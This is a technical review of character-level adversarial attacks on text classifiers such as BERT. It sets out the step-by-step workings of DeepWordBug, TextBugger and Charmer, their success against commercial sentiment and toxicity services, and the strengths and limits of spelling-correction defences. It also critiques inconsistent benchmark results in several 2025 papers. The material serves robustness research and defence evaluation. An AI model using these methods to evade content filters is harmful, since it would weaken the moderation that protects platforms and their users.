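Most of the attacks described so far replace one real word with another. A character attack instead misspells the important words so that a reader still recognises them but the classifier does not. The effect depends on how the classifier divides text into tokens.

### What a misspelling does to the input

A word-level classifier gives every string outside its dictionary the same "unknown" vector, and nearly all misspellings fall outside it. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), who introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, count about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. Changing one letter therefore removes a word from the classifier's input but leaves it legible to people.

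BERT's tokeniser can break most misspellings into pieces instead of replacing them with an unknown marker. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest, marking each continuation with "##". The table applies this rule to "charming", using an invented vocabulary that contains "charming", "charm", "char", "cha", "ming", "##ng", "##m" and "##ring".

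| Text | Word-level input | Subword input |
|---|---|---|
| charming | charming | charming |
| charmng | unknown | charm, ##ng |
| chamring | unknown | cha, ##m, ##ring |
| char ming | unknown, unknown | char, ming |

Dropping the "i" from "charming" preserves much of the meaning because "charm" stays intact, whereas swapping two letters within "charm" leaves only unrelated fragments.

Misspelling a word can change how a tokeniser splits it. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, found that BERT's tokeniser splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". They blame such splits for BERT's poor results on noisy text. When they replaced 10% of characters with those on neighbouring keys, BERT's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on two-class film-review sentences fell from 0.89 to 0.70. *LiteToken* (2026) describes a similar effect in a newer type of tokeniser.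 One extra letter turns "assembly", normally a single token, into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is so rare that it may confuse a model.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that subword and character models coped worse with misspellings than word-level models on the two-class version of SST, even though they keep part of the word. The attacker could add, drop, swap or mistype one letter inside a word, and tried every edit until one flipped the label. The last column converts the paper's accuracies to success rates.

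| Classifier's input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one edit | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 26% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 30% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 49% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 54% |

A word-level model maps nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" to the same unknown-word token, so an attacker gains little by trying different ones. BERT and the character model receive a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker can keep the most damaging one.

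*CharacterBERT* (2020) tested a character-reading version of BERT on medical texts with accidental typos rather than deliberate attacks. With 40% of the test tokens randomly misspelt, it scored about 5 F1 points higher than ordinary BERT, but less than 1 point higher on clean text. The position of a typo also makes a large difference. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), one typo in the most informative word lowered BERT's accuracy on SST from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in a random word lowered it only to 86.1%.

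### How TextBugger works

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, designed their black-box attack for commercial services that return class probabilities:

1. Split the document into sentences and query each one alone. Discard sentences whose label differs from the document's, and sort the rest by the classifier's confidence.
2. Take the top sentence and rank its words by deletion.
3. Make several edited versions of the highest-ranked word, query the classifier on each, and keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most.
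4. Compare the edited text with the original using USE. If the similarity is 0.8 or lower, abandon the attack on this text.
5. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise, go on to the next word and, when the sentence has no words left, to the next sentence.

Sorting the sentences saves time on long reviews, where much of the text may only recount the plot, but it doesn't help on SST-5, where each example is a single sentence. The similarity check is harsher than TextFooler's because it comes after the edit is chosen, so a single bad choice can end the attack.

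The attack has five kinds of edit, which Li and colleagues call "bugs".

| Edit | What it does | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Puts a space inside the word | f oolish |
| Delete | Removes a letter other than the first or last | folish |
| Swap | Exchanges two adjacent inner letters | fooilsh |
| Sub-C | Replaces a character with a lookalike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Sub-W | Replaces the word with one of its five nearest neighbours among word vectors | silly |

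TextBugger mixes character and word edits, since its Sub-W operation replaces a whole word. Among later papers, *DetectRL* (2024) lists it as sentence-level and *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) as word substitution, while *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) more accurately calls it multi-level. Benchmark results labeled "character attack" may therefore include successes that came from synonyms.

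Li and colleagues allow Insert only in words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones, though their own example, "f oolish", breaks this rule. The rule leaves four possible edits for "charming". If the attack tests one version of each edit, it needs 12 queries to finish with "charming" in the seven-word sentence and 16 to finish with "affecting" as well. The earlier example of synonym search needed 58.

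The white-box version ranks words with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every input word. The importance of word i is

C(i) = ∂F_y / ∂x_i

where F_y is the probability of the correct label. A backward pass replaces the separate deletion queries. TextBugger uses the gradient only for this ranking and still chooses each edit by measuring its effect, whereas HotFlip uses the gradient to choose the replacement too. The formula treats a word as a single number, although the word vectors in the experiments had 300 coordinates, so an implementer must decide how to combine their derivatives.

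### How DeepWordBug differs

DeepWordBug puts more work into the ranking and less into the edit. Gao and colleagues propose four ways to score the word x_i in a text of n words, where F is the classifier's score for its original prediction:

Replace-1 = F(x₁ … x_i … x_n) − F(x₁ … unknown … x_n)

Head = F(x₁ … x_i) − F(x₁ … x_{i−1})

Tail = F(x_i … x_n) − F(x_{i+1} … x_n)

Combined = Head + λ · Tail

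Suppose a classifier assigns a positive probability of 0.50 to "it's a" and 0.80 to "it's a charming". The head score of "charming" is the difference, 0.30. If the rest of the sentence scores 0.78 without "charming" and 0.88 with it, the tail score is only 0.10, because "affecting" already makes the ending positive. With λ = 1, the combined score is 0.40.

The attack then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two adjacent letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one at random. It continues until it reaches a fixed limit on edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A swap counts as two edits. DeepWordBug as published doesn't query the classifier to test its edits, so the number of queries depends only on the ranking.

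Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight datasets with an edit distance of up to 30. The table gives the mean fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

| Ranking | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |

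The head and tail scores suit a network that reads words in order. Against the convolutional network, the head score was no better than chance, and Replace-1 worked best.

AG News texts average 41 words, so one substitution in each of 30 words misspells almost three-quarters of a typical text. These edits lowered the LSTM's accuracy on AG News from 90.5% to 21.3%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. An edited email in the paper contains the phrase "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve". The random baseline lowered accuracy on AG News only to 89.3%. Thirty random misspellings in 41 words should lower accuracy further, so DeepWordBug's lead over random edits may be overstated.

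The unknown marker can also push predictions toward one class. In Gao and colleagues' spam dataset, 70% of unknown words occurred in spam, so misspellings worked better at making a legitimate email look like spam than at the spammer's goal of making spam look legitimate.

### The 2018 tests on commercial services

Li and colleagues first attacked three classifiers of their own in the white-box setting. TextBugger succeeded on 80% to 95% of film reviews while changing 4% to 10% of the words. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, it succeeded on 83% to 95% while changing about 10% of the words.

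They then ran the black-box version against ten sentiment systems and five toxicity systems. The table shows some of the results. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case.

| System | Texts | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Cloud NLP | IMDB | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | IMDB | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
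| Amazon AWS | IMDB | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| Google Cloud NLP | MR | 67.3% | 86.9% | 3.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | MR | 71.3% | 96.8% | 4.2% |
| Amazon AWS | MR | 69.1% | 95.7% | 4.8% |
| Google Perspective | Toxic comments | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM classifier | Toxic comments | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| ParallelDots | Toxic comments | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |

Against Amazon's service, TextBugger flipped the label of every IMDB review by changing fewer than three words on average. (For Azure on MR, the paper's text gives 7% of words changed instead of 4.2%.) Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which promised to fix them in the next version. The services have changed since, so these results are historical.

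TextBugger leads partly because it tests its edits. Li and colleagues note that DeepWordBug picks an edit at random, so it has to change more words. TextBugger could also substitute synonyms (Sub-W), though it used this edit less often than most others. Inserted spaces were the most common edit against Azure and Amazon, and lookalike characters were the most common against IBM Watson and Facebook's fastText. Some successful edits were trivial. In one review, changing "no" to "No" affected the prediction, probably because the classifier's word vectors distinguished capital letters.

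### What human readers noticed

Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 edited texts, all IMDB reviews or toxic comments, to workers on Mechanical Turk. Every edited text had fooled the classifier it targeted. The study collected 3,177 valid annotations from 297 workers, who gave the expected label to 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the edited ones.

The workers also marked anything that looked wrong. They found 30.1% of the added edits, compared with 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to find and replaced words the hardest. The workers seldom noticed when the digit 1 replaced the letter l.

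These results show that the edits rarely changed a reader's judgement, but IMDB reviews are long, and a reader can miss several misspellings and still know what the reviewer thought. Pruthi and colleagues found similar results in a smaller check on single film-review sentences, where 48 of 50 attacked sentences and 49 of 50 unchanged ones kept their sentiment.

Readers are more likely to notice an edit when they are looking for it. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators comparing long articles often failed to identify DeepWordBug's edits, but located 96% of them once they knew about the attack and read carefully. Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021), in *ReinforceBug*, object that DeepWordBug introduces so many spelling errors that an end user can detect it. This criticism is fairer for a text with 30 misspellings than for one with a single swapped letter.

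### Can a spelling corrector undo the edits?

The obvious defence is to correct the spelling before classifying the text. Gao and colleagues tried this with a simple Python autocorrector and an LSTM that had 88.5% accuracy on clean AG News texts.

| Edit to each selected word | Accuracy under attack | With autocorrection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
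| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Insertions are easy to repair because all the original letters are still there. A deletion removes information, and two deletions can leave a string that could have come from several words.

Li and colleagues used a context-aware spelling checker from Microsoft. On IMDB, it cut TextBugger's success rate from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon and from 70.1% to 22.2% against Google. On the shorter MR texts, TextBugger's rates after correction were 31.1% and 38.2%, compared with 22.1% and 26.9% for DeepWordBug. The checker repaired fewer than 10% of the Sub-W edits, which usually contain no spelling mistake, so an attacker who expects a spelling checker can use more of them.

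In both tests, the attacker prepared the texts without knowing about the corrector. Pruthi and colleagues instead let the attacker search for edits that worked against the corrector and classifier together. Their corrector, a word-recognition network, represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between. It predicts the intended word from the whole sentence. Swapping inner letters has no effect because "chamring" and "charming" have the same representation.

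The network recognises 10,000 words. For anything else, Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks: passing the string on unchanged, using a larger background network, or replacing the string with a neutral word such as "a". The table compares these with adversarial training and with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker. The attacker could use any of the four edit types.

| Defence for BERT | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
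|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best version recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to one edit. With the neutral word, accuracy was 88.3% under swaps, 81.1% under deletions, 78.8% under keyboard errors and 78.0% under insertions. Insertions were the easiest edit for Gao and colleagues' autocorrector to fix but the hardest here, probably because an attacker who can test the whole system has many letters to choose from.

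The neutral word won even though the background network made fewer recognition errors (6.9% of words against 10.6%). Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = average of (distinct inputs reaching the classifier / misspellings tried)

If 100 misspellings of a word lead to 11 different inputs, the sensitivity is 11%. For BERT, it was 30.3% when unknown strings passed through, 14.7% with the background network and 11.3% with the neutral word. A corrector that makes the same mistake every time gives the attacker fewer different inputs to choose from than one whose mistakes are rarer but more varied. However, the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% on a paraphrase task, because it removed correctly spelt names.

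### Edits that survive correction

Pruthi and colleagues' attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the defence depended on such restrictions. Its attack, Charmer, puts a space at each position in a text in turn to find the 20 most promising positions. It then tries every available character at those 20, keeps the most damaging edit, and repeats.

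They ran Charmer against BERT with two defences, a word recogniser like that of Pruthi and colleagues and a "robust encoding" that gives similarly spelt words the same code. The table shows Charmer's success rate on two-class SST when they lifted one restriction at a time.

| Restriction lifted | Word recogniser | Robust encoding |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| No edits to words under four characters | 74.6% | 1.0% |
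| No second edit to the same word | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No edits to the last character | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| No edits to the first character | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The edits that survive are therefore changes at the edges of words and changes that use capitals, digits, symbols or spaces. TextBugger can produce "f oolish" and "fo0lish", and DeepWordBug can change a first or last letter, so the 75% accuracy that Pruthi and colleagues restored is a poor guide to how BERT would do against either attack. A defender could add rules for digits and stray spaces, but would have to anticipate each new kind of edit.

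Retraining on attacked texts might avoid this problem, but the evidence is mixed. It barely helped in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, whereas Abad Rocamora and colleagues cut the success rate of one-character attacks from 64.0% to 20.3% by training on Charmer's edits. That training also lowered accuracy on clean text from 92.4% to 87.2% and gave no protection against word substitution.

Spelling correction can also remove useful information. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, cite work showing that people lengthen words to mark sentiment, as in "goooood". A corrector that changes this to "good" removes a cue the classifier could use, which could matter for the Twitter messages in the Emotion dataset.

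### Similarity scores for misspelt text

Researchers often assume that character edits barely change a text's meaning or, therefore, its similarity score. Scores for long texts are consistent with this assumption. Li and colleagues found that almost 90% of TextBugger's IMDB texts in the white-box setting kept a USE similarity of at least 0.9. A few damaged words in a long review can move its sentence vector only slightly.

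The scores are lower on short texts. The table shows results from Abad Rocamora and colleagues for BERT on two-class SST sentences. Edit distance measures how many characters were changed.

| Attack | Success rate | Characters changed | USE similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 0.91 |
| BAE-R | 66.4% | 10.1 | 0.83 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 |
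| Charmer | 100.0% | 1.5 | 0.90 |

DeepWordBug changed far fewer characters than TextFooler or BAE-R, yet its similarity was the lowest of the five. Encoders also use tokenisers, so a misspelling can disrupt them much as it disrupts the classifier. Sperduti and Moreo describe a test on two French versions of BERT in which the average cosine similarity between the tokens of misspelt and correct words was only 0.19 to 0.39, depending on the type of text.

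*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) compared typos with synonyms. The study took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments, averaging about 14 words, and replaced one word in each with a synonym or a typo, among other changes. Encoders trained on questions and answers scored the typo version as less similar to the original sentence than the synonym version, although a reader can usually recover the misspelled word. In encoders built on T5, the typo version's score rose with model size, and in the largest model it matched or exceeded the synonym version's.

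The choice of encoder can therefore change how the attacks rank. An encoder that is sensitive to spelling gives a harmless misspelling such as "chamring" a lower score than a synonym that shifts the meaning, while a large T5 encoder may score character edits higher. A similarity threshold also distorts the comparison. TextBugger's 0.91 is high partly because the attack abandons any text whose similarity falls to 0.8, and these texts count as failures. DeepWordBug has no such filter, which may help explain why it beat TextBugger here after losing to it in 2018. DeepWordBug also beat TextBugger against Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model, succeeding on 50.8% of the sentences compared with 41.9%.

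## The families side by side on SST-5 and Emotion

Most published results for the four families come from two-class film reviews, and each study chose its own classifiers, candidate lists and limits. Three 2025 papers led by Wenqiang Wang ran many of the older attacks side by side on SST-5 and Emotion. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VDBA, which never queries the victim. The multi-task paper introduced CEMA, which makes 100 queries for a whole dataset, and the paper on dynamic outputs introduced TDOA, which makes one or five queries per text after some preparation. All three new attacks work through surrogate models, and the papers use the older attacks as baselines to beat.

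### Results under a cap of 35 queries

In the VDBA paper, Wang and colleagues attacked the 2,210 test sentences of SST-5 and the 2,000 test messages of Emotion. The victim models were DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and RoBERTa, a BERT-like model trained for longer. Each baseline could use any information it needed, including gradients and probabilities, but could access the victim at most 35 times per text. The tables below show queries per text, calculated from the paper's totals. PSO is particle swarm search with candidate words from HowNet.

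On SST-5, the five baselines that matter here did as follows.

| Attack | DistilBERT: success | Similarity | Queries | RoBERTa: success | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BAE | 42.71% | 0.888 | 21.4 | 39.14% | 0.887 | 21.5 |
| FD | 25.20% | 0.939 | 12.6 | 22.30% | 0.982 | 9.7 |
| HotFlip | 41.50% | 0.951 | 11.5 | 29.00% | 0.951 | 11.7 |
| PSO | 45.14% | 0.954 | 11.0 | 41.50% | 0.954 | 12.4 |
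| TextBugger | 30.36% | 0.978 | 31.5 | 20.85% | 0.978 | 30.3 |

The results on Emotion were mostly lower.

| Attack | DistilBERT: success | Similarity | Queries | RoBERTa: success | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BAE | 32.25% | 0.926 | 21.8 | 32.95% | 0.923 | 21.8 |
| FD | 22.30% | 0.932 | 12.8 | 27.50% | 0.982 | 11.4 |
| HotFlip | 29.00% | 0.949 | 14.3 | 28.05% | 0.949 | 14.4 |
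| PSO | 39.50% | 0.952 | 11.8 | 37.65% | 0.951 | 12.1 |
| TextBugger | 20.85% | 0.978 | 30.3 | 21.45% | 0.978 | 30.3 |

PSO has the highest success rate of the five in every column, and TextBugger has the lowest in three of the four. PSO's lead is small on SST-5 with DistilBERT, where BAE and HotFlip differ by only 27 sentences. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point for each rate, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Two baselines outside these five each beat PSO once. HQA, a word-substitution attack that needs only the classifier's final label, reached 46.11% on SST-5 with DistilBERT, and LEAP, an improved version of particle swarm search, reached 40.58% on Emotion with DistilBERT.

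With DistilBERT, all five attacks did better on SST-5 than on Emotion. SST-5's closely spaced grades probably help.

### Where each attack spends its queries

TextBugger averages 31.5 queries against a cap of 35, so the cap must have cut many searches short. If an SST-5 sentence has about 20 words, like the film-review sentences in MR, ranking the words by deletion takes 21 queries. The remaining 14 are enough to try about three words, at up to five test edits per word. TextBugger makes small edits and abandons texts that drift too far from the original, so its similarity is the highest of the five with DistilBERT and second only to FD's with RoBERTa.

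BAE, by contrast, has a high success rate and the lowest similarity. BERT's replacements fit the sentence but sometimes change its sentiment, and those cases also count as successes. BAE's average of about 21 queries is puzzlingly low, because ranking the words should take roughly that many before the attack tests any replacement. Either many runs stopped early, as OpenAttack's version does once it has changed about a fifth of the words, or the program counted several calls as one.

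HotFlip needs no deletion queries because it uses one gradient to score every replacement at every position. This is how it nearly matches BAE on SST-5 with DistilBERT using about half the queries. FD uses only the signs of the gradient, and in the same setting it has a much lower success rate with about as many queries as HotFlip.

Wang and colleagues define queries as the calls that an attack makes to the model, but they don't say whether a backward pass counts separately from the forward pass. HotFlip's 11.5 queries cover fewer than six gradient steps if it does, and eleven if it doesn't. Either way, HotFlip's query count isn't fully comparable with those of score-based attacks, because each score-based query returns the probabilities for one text, while a gradient estimates the effect of thousands of edits. HotFlip's low count also doesn't help someone attacking a web service that returns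 only probabilities, because HotFlip needs gradients.

### What remains of a swarm

Zang and colleagues' original swarm had 60 particles, so it needed 60 queries to score its first generation. A cap of 35 queries would stop it before any particle moved. Yoo and colleagues counted an average of 2,039 queries per sentence for the swarm on MR, compared with 11 here on SST-5.

Wang and colleagues do not give the size of their swarm, but their averages limit how long it can have run. With DistilBERT on SST-5, the attack averaged 11.0 queries per sentence and failed on 54.86% of the sentences. Even if the successful attacks had used no queries, the failed ones could have averaged no more than about 20 (11.0 / 0.5486 = 20.1). A swarm that hasn't yet succeeded should keep searching until it reaches its limit, so this one probably had few particles and very few iterations.

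The program might instead have counted each batch of particles as one access. A full run of 20 generations would then count as roughly 20 queries. That would fit the averages but not the success rates. A full swarm flipped over 90% of the sentences on SST-2, which has only two classes, so the 45% on SST-5 looks much more like the result of a search that stopped early.

With so few queries, particles rarely copy words from one another, so the method does little more than try a handful of replacements from HowNet. The similarity of 0.954 is consistent with this, since the attack must have changed few words. PSO's lead under the cap is therefore stronger evidence for HowNet as a source of candidates than for swarm search.

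### TextBugger moves from the bottom to the top

The TDOA paper includes a separate test of single-label classifiers on SST-5. Wang and colleagues state no query limit for this test, but FD averaged 68 queries, so at least FD was not capped at 35 or 55. The test includes DeepWordBug but not HotFlip or PSO.

| Attack | DistilBERT: success | Similarity | Queries | RoBERTa: success | Similarity | Queries |
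|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BAE | 52.5% | 0.855 | 24.3 | 55.5% | 0.855 | 25.1 |
| FD | 40.5% | 0.929 | 68.1 | 16.4% | 0.954 | 16.3 |
| DeepWordBug | 57.0% | 0.930 | 28.0 | 48.9% | 0.951 | 30.2 |
| TextBugger | 79.1% | 0.952 | 40.3 | 69.1% | 0.951 | 49.1 |
| HQA | 37.5% | 0.948 | 34.2 | 28.5% | 0.944 | 35.2 |

Against DistilBERT, TextBugger rose from 30.4% in the VDBA table to 79.1% here, with only nine more queries on average. BAE gained ten points with three more queries. A looser limit would explain the direction of the change, because TextBugger was the attack closest to the old limit and had the most unfinished searches. Its similarity also fell from 0.978 to 0.952, as expected if it edited more words.

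But the query limit cannot be the whole explanation. HQA's success rate against DistilBERT fell from 46.1% to 37.5%, even though its average number of queries rose from 29 to 34. FD's success rate against RoBERTa also fell, from 22.3% to 16.4%, despite more queries. Extra queries should not make the same attack less successful against the same classifier, so the classifier, the settings or the method of counting must have changed as well.

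The two papers may have attacked different classifiers. The CEMA paper links to its SST-5 classifiers, a DistilBERT model published by SetFit and a large RoBERTa model. The TDOA paper identifies its classifiers only as DistilBERT-SST5 and RoBERTa-SST5. It links only to other models, which are commercial language models and emotion classifiers that return several labels. The jump from 30.4% to 79.1% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a query cap.

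In the CEMA paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues also ran five attacks, including HotFlip and PSO, on a subset of test texts to check whether attacks succeed independently of one another. PSO succeeded on 76.5%, HotFlip and TextBugger on 72.5% each, DeepWordBug on 52.5% and FD on 40.5%. They don't specify the victim model or a query limit for this test, and since every rate is a multiple of half a per cent, the subset may have had only 200 texts. The three leading attacks did far better than in the paper's main tables, and the gap between TextBugger and PSO was much smaller.

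The appendix also shows that the attacks fail on different texts. HotFlip and PSO both succeeded on 58% of the texts, and at least one of them succeeded on 91%. At least one of TextBugger and PSO succeeded on 95%. Someone testing a classifier would learn more from running attacks from two families than from running only the winner of a benchmark.

The order changes again with classifiers that can return several labels for one text. For these, Wang and colleagues report LI-ASR, the average share of the original labels that an attack removes. They fed SST-5 and Emotion texts to three classifiers trained on GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 labels.

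| Texts | Classifier | BAE | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-5 | BERT | 28.34% | 20.92% | 22.20% |
| SST-5 | DistilBERT | 34.85% | 37.56% | 28.25% |
| SST-5 | RoBERTa | 28.36% | 24.75% | 21.52% |
| Emotion | BERT | 29.34% | 34.08% | 32.05% |
| Emotion | DistilBERT | 29.04% | 39.04% | 33.57% |
| Emotion | RoBERTa | 33.20% | 33.65% | 32.42% |

DeepWordBug leads on the Emotion messages against all three classifiers, while BAE leads on the film reviews against two of them. TextBugger leads in none of the six tests, although it uses the most queries of the three attacks in five of them.

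### Two papers with one set of results

In the CEMA paper, Wang and colleagues give the baselines 55 queries per text instead of 35, yet the SST-5 results are nearly identical to those in the VDBA paper. All 16 similarities and 15 of the 16 success rates are the same. The remaining success rate, for HotFlip against RoBERTa, differs by 0.03 points. The total queries differ by up to 11, but all the averages agree to two decimal places.

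The two papers must therefore report a single set of runs. Raising the cap from 35 queries to 55 would have changed at least TextBugger's results, since that attack was so close to the lower cap. One of the stated caps is wrong, or perhaps neither applied to every attack.

The query count for CT-GAT, which uses a trained network to generate the edited text, is direct evidence against the lower cap. Against RoBERTa on SST-5, it made 82,957 queries for 2,210 sentences, an average of 37.5, and an average can't exceed the maximum. LEAP's average of 35.2 on the news dataset AG News, reported in the VDBA paper, is also above the lower cap. Both averages are possible under a cap of 55.

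### Repeated and mislabelled figures

In the VDBA paper, FD (22.30%), HotFlip (29.00%) and TextBugger (20.85%) each have the same success rate against RoBERTa on SST-5 as against DistilBERT on Emotion. TextBugger's similarity (0.978) and average queries (30.32) also match. Even one exact match would be unlikely, since both the classifiers and the texts differ. Most likely, someone copied results into the wrong column.

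Rounding suggests that the three rates came from Emotion and that the RoBERTa figures for SST-5 may be wrong. On Emotion, the rates correspond to exactly 446, 580 and 417 messages out of 2,000. On SST-5, no whole number of sentences out of 2,210 rounds to 22.30% or 20.85%. This evidence is not conclusive, because PSO's 45.14% and HotFlip's 41.50% on SST-5 with DistilBERT don't match a whole number of sentences either. Some of the rates may have had a different denominator.

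A more visible problem in the CEMA paper is that its main results table contains two sets of figures for Emotion, both with the DistilBERT emotion classifier as the stated victim.

| Attack | First set: success | Queries | Second set: success | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BAE | 31.55% | 27.0 | 32.25% | 21.8 |
| FD | 47.10% | 29.9 | 22.30% | 12.8 |
| HotFlip | 46.85% | 9.8 | 29.00% | 14.3 |
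| PSO | 46.05% | 8.9 | 39.50% | 11.8 |
| TextBugger | 35.10% | 11.4 | 20.85% | 30.3 |

CEMA's success rate is 80.80% in the first set and 65.40% in the second. Three tables in the appendix list the 80.8% under the SST-5 classifier, so the first set probably shows results for Emotion messages given to a film-review classifier. Wang and colleagues ran each dataset through both kinds of classifier to test whether one text could fool several models at once. A message about someone's feelings has no correct grade as a film review, so a success there means only that the label changed.

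The second set matches the VDBA results only after a correction. In 15 of 16 cases, the CEMA paper's query totals for Emotion are about 10.5% higher than the VDBA paper's, which matches the ratio of 2,210 to 2,000. It seems that someone multiplied the Emotion averages by 2,210, the number of SST-5 sentences. To correct for this, the averages in the table above are the totals divided by 2,210. In the sixteenth case, FD against RoBERTa, the success rate also differs (17.50% in one paper and 27.50% in the other).

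Another doubt is whether the RoBERTa columns for Emotion measure attacks on a six-class emotion classifier. The CEMA paper links to a model trained on GoEmotions, whose 28 labels do not match the six in Emotion. A classifier with many fine-grained labels may be easier to switch from one label to another. Wang and colleagues tested this in the VDBA paper by attacking SST-5 sentences. VDBA succeeded on 45.03% of them when RoBERTa had been trained on SST-5, and on 85.68% when it had been trained on GoEmotions.

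The papers are inconsistent in how they name and cite some attacks. All three use TextBugger as a baseline but cite the paper that introduced PWWS for it. This is probably a citation error, because the VDBA paper describes an attack that uses character edits and a Jacobian matrix, which fits TextBugger and not PWWS. The VDBA paper also expands FD as "Frequency Domain", although the attack it cites relies on forward derivatives. It describes HotFlip as replacing words, while the CEMA paper lists HotFlip as a character attack. "Leap" is the improved particle swarm attack in the VDBA paper, but the TDOA paper cites LeapAttack, a different method that uses only the final label.

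Wang and colleagues published the CEMA comparison at ACL, a leading language processing conference, whose peer reviewers also missed these errors.

### Weak baselines and winning newcomers

In each of the three papers, the new attack had the highest attack success rate (ASR). On SST-5 with DistilBERT, VDBA reached 52.08% and CEMA reached 73.57%, each against 46.11% for the best baseline. The VDBA paper's abstract calls the 52.08% an "ASR improvement", but it is the success rate itself, and the improvement over HQA, VDBA's best baseline, was about six points. TDOA reached 82.68% against TextBugger's 79.1% when it could try five edited versions of each text. With one version it reached 50.6%, behind TextBugger, DeepWordBug and BAE.

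New attacks often beat the baselines in their own papers, since few researchers would publish an attack that did worse. But some results suggest that the baselines in these papers were unusually weak. When Wang and colleagues ran VDBA with FD as its only source of edits, it fooled DistilBERT on 31.27% of SST-5 sentences, compared with 25.20% for FD with direct access to DistilBERT's gradients. In the CEMA paper, TextBugger's edits fooled the SST-5 classifier 50.4% of the time when they were made on a surrogate, but only 30.36% of the time when TextBugger attacked the classifier directly. On Emotion, the rates were 34.8% and 20.85%.

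One would expect the opposite, because an edit that works on a surrogate often fails on the victim, whereas a direct attack can check each edit on the victim itself. The query cap plausibly explains the result, since an attacker can query a surrogate without limit and so make more edits. Consistent with this, VDBA's version with FD alone had a lower similarity (0.916) than direct FD (0.939). The comparison is therefore between an unrestricted search on a surrogate and a restricted search on the victim. It is fair for an attacker who has only 35 queries, but it shows little about how strong the older attacks are in general.

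Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the VDBA paper that the baselines would do better with more queries. They refer readers to an appendix for results without a query limit, but the cross-reference is broken.

### Emotion without a tight cap

Two studies by other groups provide a check on the Emotion results. Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, introduced a method that inserts, replaces or removes words at random and tends to keep changes that fool the classifier while leaving the text similar to the original. They compared it with older attacks on a DistilBERT classifier with 97% accuracy. They describe no query cap, but they accepted an edited text only if its USE similarity exceeded 0.5 and less than 25% of the words had changed.

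| Attack | Success | USE similarity | Words changed | Seconds per text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BAE | 62.68% | 0.883 | 7.7% | 21.7 |
| Faster genetic attack | 78.21% | 0.894 | 9.8% | 414.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 85.90% | 0.871 | 9.2% | 707.9 |
| PWWS | 91.75% | 0.901 | 10.2% | 0.7 |
| PSO | 94.76% | 0.921 | 12.0% | 73.8 |
| Fraud's Bargain | 99.15% | 0.925 | 7.3% | 120.2 |

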